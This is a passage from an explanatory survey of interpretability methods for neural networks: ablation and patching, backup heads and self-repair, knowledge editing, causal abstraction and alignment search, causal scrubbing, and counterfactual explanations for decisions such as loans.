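Setting this neuron to zero removes its signal and also sends the opposite signal, more strongly than the false statement does. Setting it to its average leaves half of the original signal in place. For a neuron with activations of 1 and −1, zero would be the midpoint. Two researchers who both "remove" a neuron may therefore disagree about its importance because their methods measure different effects.

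Replacing a component's activation with one from another input uses a value that the component really takes, but the result depends on which input the researcher picks. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each test. On average, the replacements brought a layer's direct contribution to the answer close to zero, but the effects of individual replacements varied widely.

### Redundant parts

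Even with a suitable replacement, testing components one at a time can mislead. Suppose a network's output is max(a, b), the larger of two activations, and a = b = 1. Setting either activation to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. A researcher who tested them only one at a time could conclude that neither activation matters, although together they determine the output.

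Patching can give the opposite impression. In a corrupted run where a = b = 0, restoring either activation brings the output back to 1, so each gets a score of 100 per cent. If the output were instead the smaller of the two activations, removing either would reduce it to 0, and restoring only one would leave it at 0. Removal tests whether a component is necessary while the others work normally, whereas restoration tests whether it is sufficient while the others remain corrupted.

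Something similar to the first case happens in GPT-2. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) returns to the task with Mary and John. Three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output. In the intact model, the logit for the right name exceeds the logit for the wrong one by 2.57. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

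Backups are hard to find because they may do nothing until another part fails. Let a = 1 and b = 0.9 in the max example. Removing b alone has no effect, as if it were irrelevant, but once a is gone, removing b lowers the output from 0.9 to 0. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant part. They therefore measure each head's effect before and after removing the three main heads, and look for heads whose effect grows.

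This method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. The best method that examined only the intact model reached 67 per cent. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, this method's figure fell to about 40 per cent, so the result depends on which heads are missing. The method is less useful for an unfamiliar behaviour, because someone must first identify the main components.

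### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time. A later attention layer often responded by contributing more to the correct answer, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less after the intervention.

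In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. A layer could therefore contribute a lot to an answer and still seem unimportant when researchers removed it. Backups appeared in the Chinchilla model even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups develop because of dropout.

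The word "repair" suggests that a component detects damage and switches on. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components are already at work in the intact model, where they act as counterweights. When the component they oppose loses its signal, their opposition weakens, and the answer partly recovers. A single removal can't distinguish these explanations, so Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in steps. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise suddenly, while a counterweight should respond in proportion:

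E(λ) = own + γλ.

E is the component's contribution to the correct answer, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is negative for a counterweight.

Ahmad and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to the results at three doses also predicted the results at two doses between them fairly well. This is good evidence against a sudden switch within the normal range of activations, though other smooth curves might fit too. The components were selected for their link to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere in a model.

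They also examined GPT-2's circuit for the task with Mary and John, where seven of the ten heads they could test behaved like counterweights. This description and Gong and colleagues' description of dormant backups could both be right about some heads, although they seem to conflict. Suppose a head has an "own" contribution of 1 and γ = −1. In the intact model, where λ = 1, its contribution is 0, so it looks dormant. When a researcher removes the signal, λ becomes 0 and the contribution rises to 1, so the head becomes important without anything switching on.

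*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures the sources of repair separately in GPT-2 XL. When researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from components other than the heads known to suppress copying. With twenty or more heads removed, these other components restored at least twice as much as the suppressing heads. Their contribution is a net change across many components, so it could include further counterweights. Repair also occurred in another model when some heads' weights were stored with very low precision rather than removed, so it isn't just a response to setting components to zero.

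Some layers counteract each other even when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of open-weight models, layers tend to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The contributions of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. This supports the view that compensation is often part of a model's normal operation. However, they didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backups there.

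### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

After tracing facts to the middle MLPs, Meng and colleagues tried to change those facts. Their method, ROME, slightly changes the weights of one MLP so that, for example, the model associates the Space Needle with Paris. The method worked well, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this inference fact by fact. They measured the tracing effect at different layers for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gets right. They then edited the same facts at those layers. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects.

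ROME edits were not generally more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and found that tracing explained at most a further 3.2 per cent of the variance.

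ROME's high success rate can't fully explain why tracing predicted so little. ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to predict. But across all the methods and tasks, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, leaving 41.5 per cent that tracing could have helped explain.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information carried at another. In the max example, if a = 1 and b = 0, the output of 1 comes entirely from a, but setting b to 2 changes the output to 2. This edit shows that b can control the output, but not that b produced the original answer. Tracing can therefore correctly identify where a model carries a fact and still be a poor guide to editing, because the two experiments estimate different quantities. The study covered short factual prompts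 in English and two fairly small models, and it compared whole layers, so a more precise method of locating facts might guide editing better.

Researchers continue to use tracing in work on editing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies Meng and colleagues' three runs to models that fill in hidden words instead of always writing from left to right. It compares these with ordinary language models only on facts to which both gave similar probabilities in the clean run, which is sensible because the results are shares of a total effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes editing based on localisation in its survey of uses for AI safety. But continued use doesn't answer Hase and colleagues' objection, because it doesn't show that, for individual facts, edits at the traced location work better than edits elsewhere.

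### What would this text have said?

The experiments so far measure changes in logits or probabilities. One can also ask how a particular text would have read if a component had been different. Running the altered model again isn't enough to find out, because a language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the new text may differ just by chance.

Ravfogel and colleagues' method adds a random number to each token's logit and chooses the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, each token has exactly its usual chance of being chosen. To get a structural counterfactual, a researcher finds random numbers that are consistent with the original text, alters the model and generates text again with the same numbers. Many sets of numbers may fit one text, so the result is usually a range of possible texts.

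Suppose a model gives three possible next words the following probabilities, before and after a change to one of its components.

| Next word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | 50% | 40% |
| nurse | 30% | 24% |
| teacher | 20% | 36% |

The original text said "doctor". The probabilities show that this word becomes less common, but not what would have happened in this text. Under Ravfogel and colleagues' method, "doctor" would have stayed in 80 per cent of cases and become "teacher" in the other 20 per cent. It could not have become "nurse", because the change reduced both words' probabilities by the same proportion, so "doctor" would still be chosen over "nurse" with the same random numbers.

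This answer depends on how the model picks its words. Another common procedure gives each word a section of the range from 0 to 100 and draws a single number from that range. Before the change, "doctor" might have 0 to 50, "nurse" 50 to 80 and "teacher" the rest. Afterwards, "doctor" has 0 to 40 and "nurse" 40 to 64. If the same number were drawn, "doctor" would again stay in 80 per cent of cases, but in the other 20 per cent it would become "nurse". Each word has the same probability under both procedures, so no number of generated texts could show which one a model uses.

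## Experiments that test a whole account of a model's computation

Patching can show that a component affects the output, but not what the component computes. Researchers need a different kind of experiment to test an account of the whole computation, such as the hypothesis that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third to the result.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers have all of a network's weights but lack a simpler description that people can understand and that is true of the network. Such a description needs to be a causal abstraction of the network, which means that interventions on a simple algorithm have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network. An account therefore has two parts, an algorithm and an alignment, which pairs each of the algorithm's variables with some part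 of the network.

### Swapping one step of a calculation

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* explains the test with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The proposed algorithm first computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z. The proposed alignment is that the network's activations at some location L hold S.

1. Run the algorithm on a base input, (1, 2, 3). S is 3 and the output is 6.
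2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6). Now S is 9.
3. Return to the base input but set S to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Do the same to the network: run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at L with those from its run on (4, 5, 6). The account predicts an output of 12.

An interchange intervention is a form of activation patching with a stricter standard of success, because the proposed algorithm predicts exactly what the model's output should be after the patch.

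An output of 12 would rule out some rival accounts. If L held only x, the network would output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if L held the complete sum, it would output 15. But if L held y + z, the output would also be 12, from 1 + 11. The source (4, 6, 9) is more useful because it gives a different output for each pair: 13 if L holds x + y, 16 if L holds y + z, and 15 if L holds x + z.

Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, the share in which the network's output matches the algorithm's:

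accuracy = (number of swaps with matching outputs) / (number of swaps tested).

Three digits allow 1,000 inputs and so a million pairs of base and source. If the network matched the algorithm on every pair, and on every swap of the algorithm's other variables, the algorithm would be a causal abstraction of the network. Unlike a probe, which might find information about z at L, the swaps would also show whether the network uses that information from there.

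An account can be perfectly accurate and still explain very little if it is too simple. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained the small version of GPT-2 to add three numbers, x, y and z, each between 1 and 10, and tested several accounts at each of its 12 layers. They could swap each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, x + y fitted better than the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 has no access to z while it processes y, but the fit was not perfect.

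One account was that some set of 256 dimensions holds the total. It scored perfectly at every layer, even the early ones, where the network still had the three numbers separately. This is because swapping everything the answer depends on makes the network give the source input's answer, whether or not it has started adding.

### Learning what to swap

The account may be right about the algorithm but hard to test because a variable is spread over many neurons. Suppose a network stores two variables, p and q, in two neurons, one holding p + q and the other p − q. A base input with p = 1 and q = 2 gives activations (3, −1), and a source input with p = 5 and q = 4 gives (9, 1). Replacing either neuron's base activation with its source activation changes both variables. To change only p, a researcher must instead replace the component along the direction in which both neurons rise equally. This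 gives (7, 3), the activations for p = 5 and q = 2.

Distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, finds such directions automatically. It replaces the base activations h_b with

h_b + RᵀR(h_s − h_b),

where h_s are the source activations and the rows of the matrix R are k directions at right angles to one another. The formula changes the activations along those k directions and leaves the rest alone. The search starts with arbitrary directions, makes swaps, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's predictions, and adjusts R to reduce the errors. The network's own weights stay fixed. In the original method, researchers choose k themselves, while a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it.

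Because the search trains R to produce agreement, researchers need to measure accuracy on new swaps. Even a perfect result may hide finer structure. The 2023 paper reports perfect alignments for equality between two items and for entailment between two words, as "dog" entails "animal". However, the part of the network aligned with entailment could be split into parts that represented the identities of the words. The part aligned with equality had no such split, so that network seemed to store the relation itself.

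### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually change the output. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a complementary test, in which researchers make every replacement that should leave the behaviour unchanged if their account is correct.

Causal scrubbing tests an account of a model's computation by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the account is right. In one example, a model takes three numbers and should return "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. The proposed account is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, a later component D combines the results, and component C is irrelevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3, so if the account is right, A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other without hurting the model's performance. C's activation can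 come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the account allows in a single run, then repeats the process with other randomly chosen inputs. If the model performs much worse, the account has left out something important.

Redwood Research prefers to replace a component's activation with one from another input, rather than with zero or an average, because calling a component "irrelevant" usually means that it carries no useful information about this particular input.

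Redwood Research acknowledges that the test can miss some wrong accounts, because it checks only whether a component and the matching step in the account treat the same inputs alike. The test also favors vague accounts. An account that treats the whole model as a single step permits few replacements, so the test is unlikely to reject it.

### Comparing the methods

Until recently, researchers mostly evaluated new methods on tasks and measures they chose themselves. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a common benchmark with four tasks: the task with Mary and John, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. It includes four ordinary language models, with 117 million to 8 billion parameters, and a fifth model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit.

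One half of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. It measures how much of the model's behaviour survives when only the circuit works normally:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the difference in logits between two answers and "nothing" means that researchers have replaced the activations of every component. As with patching, 1 means that all of the behaviour survives and 0 that none does. The benchmark averages over circuits of many sizes and reports two scores, because researchers had been mixing two goals. The first score rewards any circuit with a high f. The second measures the distance between f and 1, so it penalises a circuit that does the task better than the full model, perhaps because it leaves out components that get in the way.

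The other half scores methods for finding variables by their interchange-intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers often present as a model's natural units, did no better than plain neurons. The comparison somewhat favours alignment search, which uses the algorithm's predictions to learn its directions, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features without information about the target variable. The result is still disappointing for sparse autoencoders, because people want to use their features to find particular concepts.

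Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on an open competition based on the benchmark. For the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2, the best entries had a distance score of 0.02. A perfect score is 0, and random circuits scored 0.75. Existing methods had already reached 0.03, so there was little room for improvement. The best method also depended on which of the two scores was used.

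The gains were larger for variables, where a single team entered two extensions of alignment search. One adds a non-linear function, tanh, after the rotation. The other also adds a small neural network. These are the average accuracies for Llama 3.1, in per cent, over layers and types of swap:

| Variable | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder | Alignment search | With tanh | With small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
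| A city's continent | 68 | 64 | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| A city's country | 53 | 50 | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| A city's language | 58 | 55 | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Position of the right answer | 66 | 58 | 77 | – | 81 |
| The carried 1 in an addition | 47 | 38 | 54 | 53 | – |

The extensions helped most with facts about cities and not at all with the carried 1. But higher accuracy is progress only if it means a method has found what the model does, and two results from the same year cast doubt on that.

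### How many accounts fit one network?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can meet the usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

In one experiment, a network with six hidden neurons contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Interpreting each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, gave an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations of the same network.

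Starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for it in the network can still leave more than one explanation. XOR, for example, can be computed by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accepting either. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of aligning them with the network that had perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, meaning that swapping internal values between inputs always produced the output the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect alignments, so the swaps couldn't show which one the network used, or where.

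Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing, and the circuit counts are lower bounds because the researchers skipped the largest circuits. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment.

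The explanations disagree somewhat less than the numbers imply. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and many of the circuits could differ only by a neuron that has no effect. XOR is also an unusually weak test because it has only four inputs apart from noise, so few swaps could expose a wrong account. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, although the decline levelled off after four gates.

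The problem persisted in a more realistic task. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Enumerating all the explanations of a large language model is infeasible, so nobody knows whether richer behaviour rules out explanations faster than extra size adds them.

### Can any network match any algorithm?

Distributed alignment search considers only straight directions in activation space. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed any reversible map between activations and variables, and proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs it. The theorem has five assumptions:

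- One could list all the possible inputs, as one can with texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem covers swaps of values that arise from real inputs, the kind researchers normally use. The idea is that each input produces distinct activations, so a complicated enough map can act as a lookup table. For any base and source, the table leads to activations that make the network output whatever the algorithm would, so the perfect agreement comes from the map.

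The first four assumptions are fairly realistic for language models, although some can fail in practice. The last was unnecessary in the experiments. Sutter and colleagues used the task with Mary and John and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With non-linear maps, they reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

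Non-linear maps also removed apparent evidence about where a small network, which compared pairs of items, held each variable. Linear maps worked well in the network's early layers and poorly in the third, but non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in all three.

These maps generalised to new sentences, but their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names absent from the training data. A map that captures how a model represents word order should work whatever names the sentence contains. Testing on new content is therefore a good way to detect a map that has memorised its answers.

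Another response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of these maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, which is what one would expect if the maps were measuring something in the model. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they too may learn part of the answer. There is also evidence that models represent some concepts non-linearly, which linear maps would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a map should be.

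Arad and colleagues cite this work and ask for more controls before concluding that the non-linear entries in their competition found real variables. The theorem is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the gains were spurious, because the maps in the competition were much more restricted. The tanh function acts on each rotated coordinate separately. If the method reverses it exactly after a swap, the result is the same as it would be without tanh, so any improvement must come from better training of the rotation. Arad and colleagues describe the small neural network as active only during training. The two methods also scored very similarly, which would be surprising if flexibility were the main reason for the gains.

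A direct check would be to run the same methods on Llama with random weights. Another would be to use the benchmark's hidden test set for the Mary and John task. That set contains new names, and Sutter and colleagues' maps failed on new names. But the team didn't enter that task.

### Directions that switch on an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that swapping activations along even a single direction can be misleading, because the swap may activate a dormant pathway and change the output by a route the model doesn't normally use.

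This can happen, for example, in a three-neuron network. The input x is either 1 or −1, and the answer is the sign of the output.

- Neuron 1 equals x, but nothing later in the network reads it.
- Neuron 2 is always 0.
- Neuron 3 equals x.
- The output is neuron 3 plus three times neuron 2.

The input reaches the output through neuron 3. But suppose a researcher swaps the value along the direction in which neurons 1 and 2 rise together. These neurons are at (1, 0) for the base x = 1 and at (−1, 0) for the source x = −1. The swap moves them from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the output becomes 1 − 3 = −2, so the answer flips to that of the source. The answer also flips when the base and source are reversed, so the direction has perfect interchange-intervention accuracy as the place where the network represents x.

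Swapping neurons 1 and 2 completely, instead of just one direction within them, can catch this. The complete swap gives (−1, 0) and leaves the output at 1. If the direction were part of the model's normal computation, a swap that includes it should also have flipped the output.

According to a summary by Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues' 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues included the argument that explanations from alignment search remain useful because researchers can use them to predict and control the model's behaviour. Both sides can be right, because controlling a model doesn't require knowing how it normally works. In the small network, researchers can use the misleading direction to control the answer, but it doesn't show them how the network normally gets that answer or which part to remove to disable a behaviour.

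### Controls with random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis methods found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs similar checks. In its simplest example, a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

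The correlations are easy to dismiss, since anyone who tests enough activations will find some by luck, and a standard correction removes them. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because random weights can still pass on information about which words a sentence contains. The paper recommends running the same analysis on the trained network and on copies with random weights, and checking whether the trained network does better. By this standard, a score of 100 per cent on a trained model would be no evidence, because Sutter and colleagues got the same score on an untrained one.

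Besides a network with random weights, a copy of the model from partway through training is a useful comparison, because it can show whether a mechanism appeared when the model learned the task. A copy with only one block reset can show whether that block matters. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns similar comparisons into formal tests and applies them to six circuits from earlier papers. The tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in that circuit, and whether the circuit is as small as it could be.

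Such controls can reveal that a method finds explanations where there are none, but they can't be used to choose among several explanations of a trained network, which is the problem with XOR. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges this limit and calls passing such controls a low bar. It attributes much of the difficulty for causal methods to overdetermination, where several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour, as with GPT-2's backup heads. More targeted interventions could help to distinguish the explanations in such cases.

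### Making narrower claims

An account may also be right about some inputs and wrong about others, which an average accuracy hides. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for the inputs on which an account holds. They trained GPT-2 to evaluate statements of the form

(A and B) or C.

Alignment search found directions at one location in layer 7 that seemed to hold the final answer, with an accuracy of about 78 per cent. To interpret this, the researchers took pairs of inputs and checked whether swaps each way gave the predicted outputs. They then looked for a large group of inputs in which almost every pair passed.

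In nearly all the inputs in this group, "A and B" was false, so the answer was the same as C. A location that holds only C therefore looks as if it holds the answer. The numbers fit this explanation well. If A, B and C are each true half the time, independently of one another, swapping C alone would match the predicted answer in 81 per cent of cases. Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the account as a separate variable and found a nearly perfect alignment for it elsewhere in the network.

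If researchers divide the inputs after seeing the results, they can make almost any account look good by discarding its failures. Li and colleagues therefore train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If the classifier succeeds, the account specifies which inputs it covers, and others can test it on them. Pîslar and colleagues do something similar for addition by combining several accounts and assigning each input to one of them or to none. They found that the more inputs they tried to explain, the less accurate the explanation became.

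Accuracy also depends on which swaps researchers choose, and Asiaee argues that they should state that choice as part of the claim. An account may be accurate when each variable has a 10 per cent chance of being swapped but inaccurate when the chance is 50 per cent. His error bounds hold even if researchers watch the results come in and stop when they like, or if they concentrate on suspected failures and weight the results accordingly.

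For example, suppose that a difficult type of swap makes up 10 per cent of the cases a claim is about, and that the account fails on half of those and on nothing else. The true failure rate is 5 per cent. A researcher looking for failures might use difficult swaps in 55 per cent of the tests, and would then see failures in 27.5 per cent of them. Multiplying each difficult result by 10/55 and each of the others by 90/45 brings the estimate back to 5 per cent. However, the bounds measure only how reliably one account matches the network, so they can't show which of the XOR network's 159 alignments is right, because all of them would pass with perfect scores.

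One can avoid choosing among such accounts by testing whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying it, as Sun and Toneva (2026) do in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They make many variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour. They then check whether the internal activations of one model's variants resemble those of the other model about as closely as they resemble those of the model they were made from. On the task with Mary and John, scores averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and the Pythia family, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families, but Sun and Toneva relied on those studies to identify which parts they could safely alter.

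The more radical reply is to stop expecting a single true explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that assume different basic quantities but make the same predictions. On this view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control the model. Researchers then need to specify which predictions and interventions they mean, because two accounts that predict the same results for every swap tried so far may predict different results for the next one.

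In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reports that fully explaining how a model works has been hard, and that Anthropic's interpretability team will now concentrate on safety work that could bring results within 18 months. Methods that turn a model's internal activity into readable text have been more successful. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them, but the team doesn't yet trust them as a main line of defence.

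## Counterfactual explanations found by searching over inputs

One can also explain a decision without looking inside the model, by changing the input and running the model again. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted people affected by automated decisions to be able to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without having to understand a network with millions of parameters. Their explanations have the form "if your savings had been 30,000, and everything else in your file had stayed the same, the bank would have approved the loan".

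### The search

The method keeps the model f fixed and looks for the input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the original input, y′ is the output the person wants, and d measures the distance between two inputs. The first term penalises outputs that differ from y′, and the second penalises large changes to the input. The weight λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. If λ is very small, leaving the input unchanged gives the lowest total, so the search keeps raising λ until the output is close enough to y′.

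The loan applicant from earlier earns 75,000, has 25,000 in savings and scores 200,000 under the bank's rule, S + 5B. The bank requires 225,000. Suppose the search may change only the savings, counts 10,000 of savings as one unit of distance and measures the score in thousands. It then gives these results:

| λ | Savings found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.001 | 28,000 | 215,000 |
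| 0.01 | 29,800 | 224,000 |
| 0.1 | 29,980 | 224,900 |

The savings approach 30,000 but always stop slightly short, because the last few dollars would increase the distance by more than they would reduce the error. Someone who needs the bank's approval therefore has to aim slightly above the threshold.

The bank's rule is a straight line, but most models are more complicated. The search usually improves its answer in small steps, and it can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small step makes the answer worse although a better one exists further away. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random points and keep the best result.

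### Which change is the smallest?

A change of 5,000 means something different for salaries than for savings, so the distance has to put features on a common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. To calculate it, find the median, measure how far each person is from it, and take the median of those differences. If five customers have savings of 15,000, 20,000, 25,000, 30,000 and 90,000, the median is 25,000 and the differences are 10,000, 5,000, 0, 5,000 and 65,000. The median absolute deviation is 5,000, and it would be the same if the richest customer had a million.

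In the loan example, raising the salary alone to 100,000 and raising the savings alone to 30,000 both produce a score of exactly 225,000. So does every other combination on the line S + 5B = 225,000. The applicant sees whichever one the distance puts closest:

| Distance | Salary | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled, with a MAD of 20,000 for salary and 10,000 for savings | 75,000 | 30,000 |
| Scaled, with a MAD of 20,000 for salary and 2,000 for savings | 100,000 | 25,000 |
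| Ordinary straight-line distance in dollars | 75,962 | 29,808 |

With the first distance, the savings route has length 5,000/10,000 = 0.5 and the salary route has length 25,000/20,000 = 1.25. With the second, savings vary less between customers, so the same 5,000 change has length 2.5 and the salary route is shorter. All three answers are correct about the bank's rule. Minimizing the scaled distance also tends to change few features, because the shortest route puts the whole change into the feature that gains the most points per unit of distance. Minimizing the straight-line distance spreads the change over both features.

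Wachter and colleagues found similar differences in a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. The network predicted a below-average result for one black student with a grade-point average of 2.4 and an exam score of 28.5. The researchers asked what would have produced an average prediction.

| Distance | Grade-point average | Exam score | Race |
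|---|---|---|---|
| Squared differences, unscaled | 4.8 | 29.4 | White |
| Squared differences, scaled | 2.6 | 35.7 | White |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 2.4 | 35.8 | White |

The unscaled distance counts a one-point change in grade average the same as a one-point change in exam score, although grades vary much less, so the search suggests a grade average that is impossible on the usual four-point scale. The search also initially set race to −0.4 because it treated race as an ordinary number. The researchers fixed this by running the search once for each permitted value of race and taking the closer result.

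For both black students in the examples, the explanation changed their race to white with every distance measure the researchers used. This is evidence that the network used race in those cases, because changing race would only have added distance if it didn't affect the output. But an explanation that leaves race alone doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because there may be other ways to change the output that involve race.

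### What the search can establish

A counterfactual explanation shows how the model's output depends on its input, not what would happen if someone changed their life.

*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) gives an example from a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education, one explanation was that the model would predict the higher income if she finished professional school, worked 57 hours a week and got married. Marriage probably appears because married people in the data tend to earn more. The explanation is correct about the model, but it isn't evidence that getting married would raise her pay.

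Wachter and colleagues chose not to use a causal model of the world. They argue that accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to the public, and that people can use counterfactual explanations to check their files for mistakes. Their approach suits such checks well. If the bank had recorded savings of 25,000 when the applicant had 30,000, correcting the entry would change nothing else in the file, and the bank would approve the loan.

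### Offering several realistic options

One explanation may be of little use to a person who can't make that particular change. Mothilal and colleagues' method, DiCE, looks for k counterfactuals, c₁ to cₖ, at the same time. It minimises

average miss + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × det(K),

where det(K) is the determinant of a table of similarities, with entries 1/(1 + distance between cᵢ and cⱼ). For two counterfactuals at distance D from each other, the determinant is

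1 − 1/(1 + D)².

The score is 0 if the two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. DiCE measures the distance between them by averaging the scaled differences over the features. With the first pair of MADs in the loan example, a suggestion to have a salary of 100,000 and another to have savings of 30,000 are 0.875 apart and score about 0.72. Two suggestions to raise savings, one to 30,000 and the other to 30,100, would score only 0.01.

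DiCE also replaces squared error with a loss that stops penalising the output once it is safely on the right side of the threshold. Squared error can push a counterfactual far past the threshold, towards complete certainty, and so require larger changes than necessary. Afterwards, DiCE restores features that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as the decision doesn't flip back.

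Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four data sets about income, loans and bail. Nearly all its counterfactuals changed the model's prediction, even when they asked for ten at once, whereas simpler methods returned more duplicates or failures as the number requested grew. On one set of loan data, DiCE's counterfactuals were up to eleven times as diverse as those of the simpler methods. They were also further from the original input, because finding varied counterfactuals requires searching further away.

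Other methods try to make the suggestions realistic. Wachter and colleagues themselves noted the danger of ignoring realism. In image recognition, the same kind of search produces "adversarial perturbations", tiny changes that people can barely see but make a model mislabel a picture. A camera would be unlikely to take the altered picture, even though it is very close to the original.

There are several ways to avoid unrealistic inputs:

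- Add a penalty for being far from real data. One method uses prototypes, typical examples of the wanted class, to guide the search.
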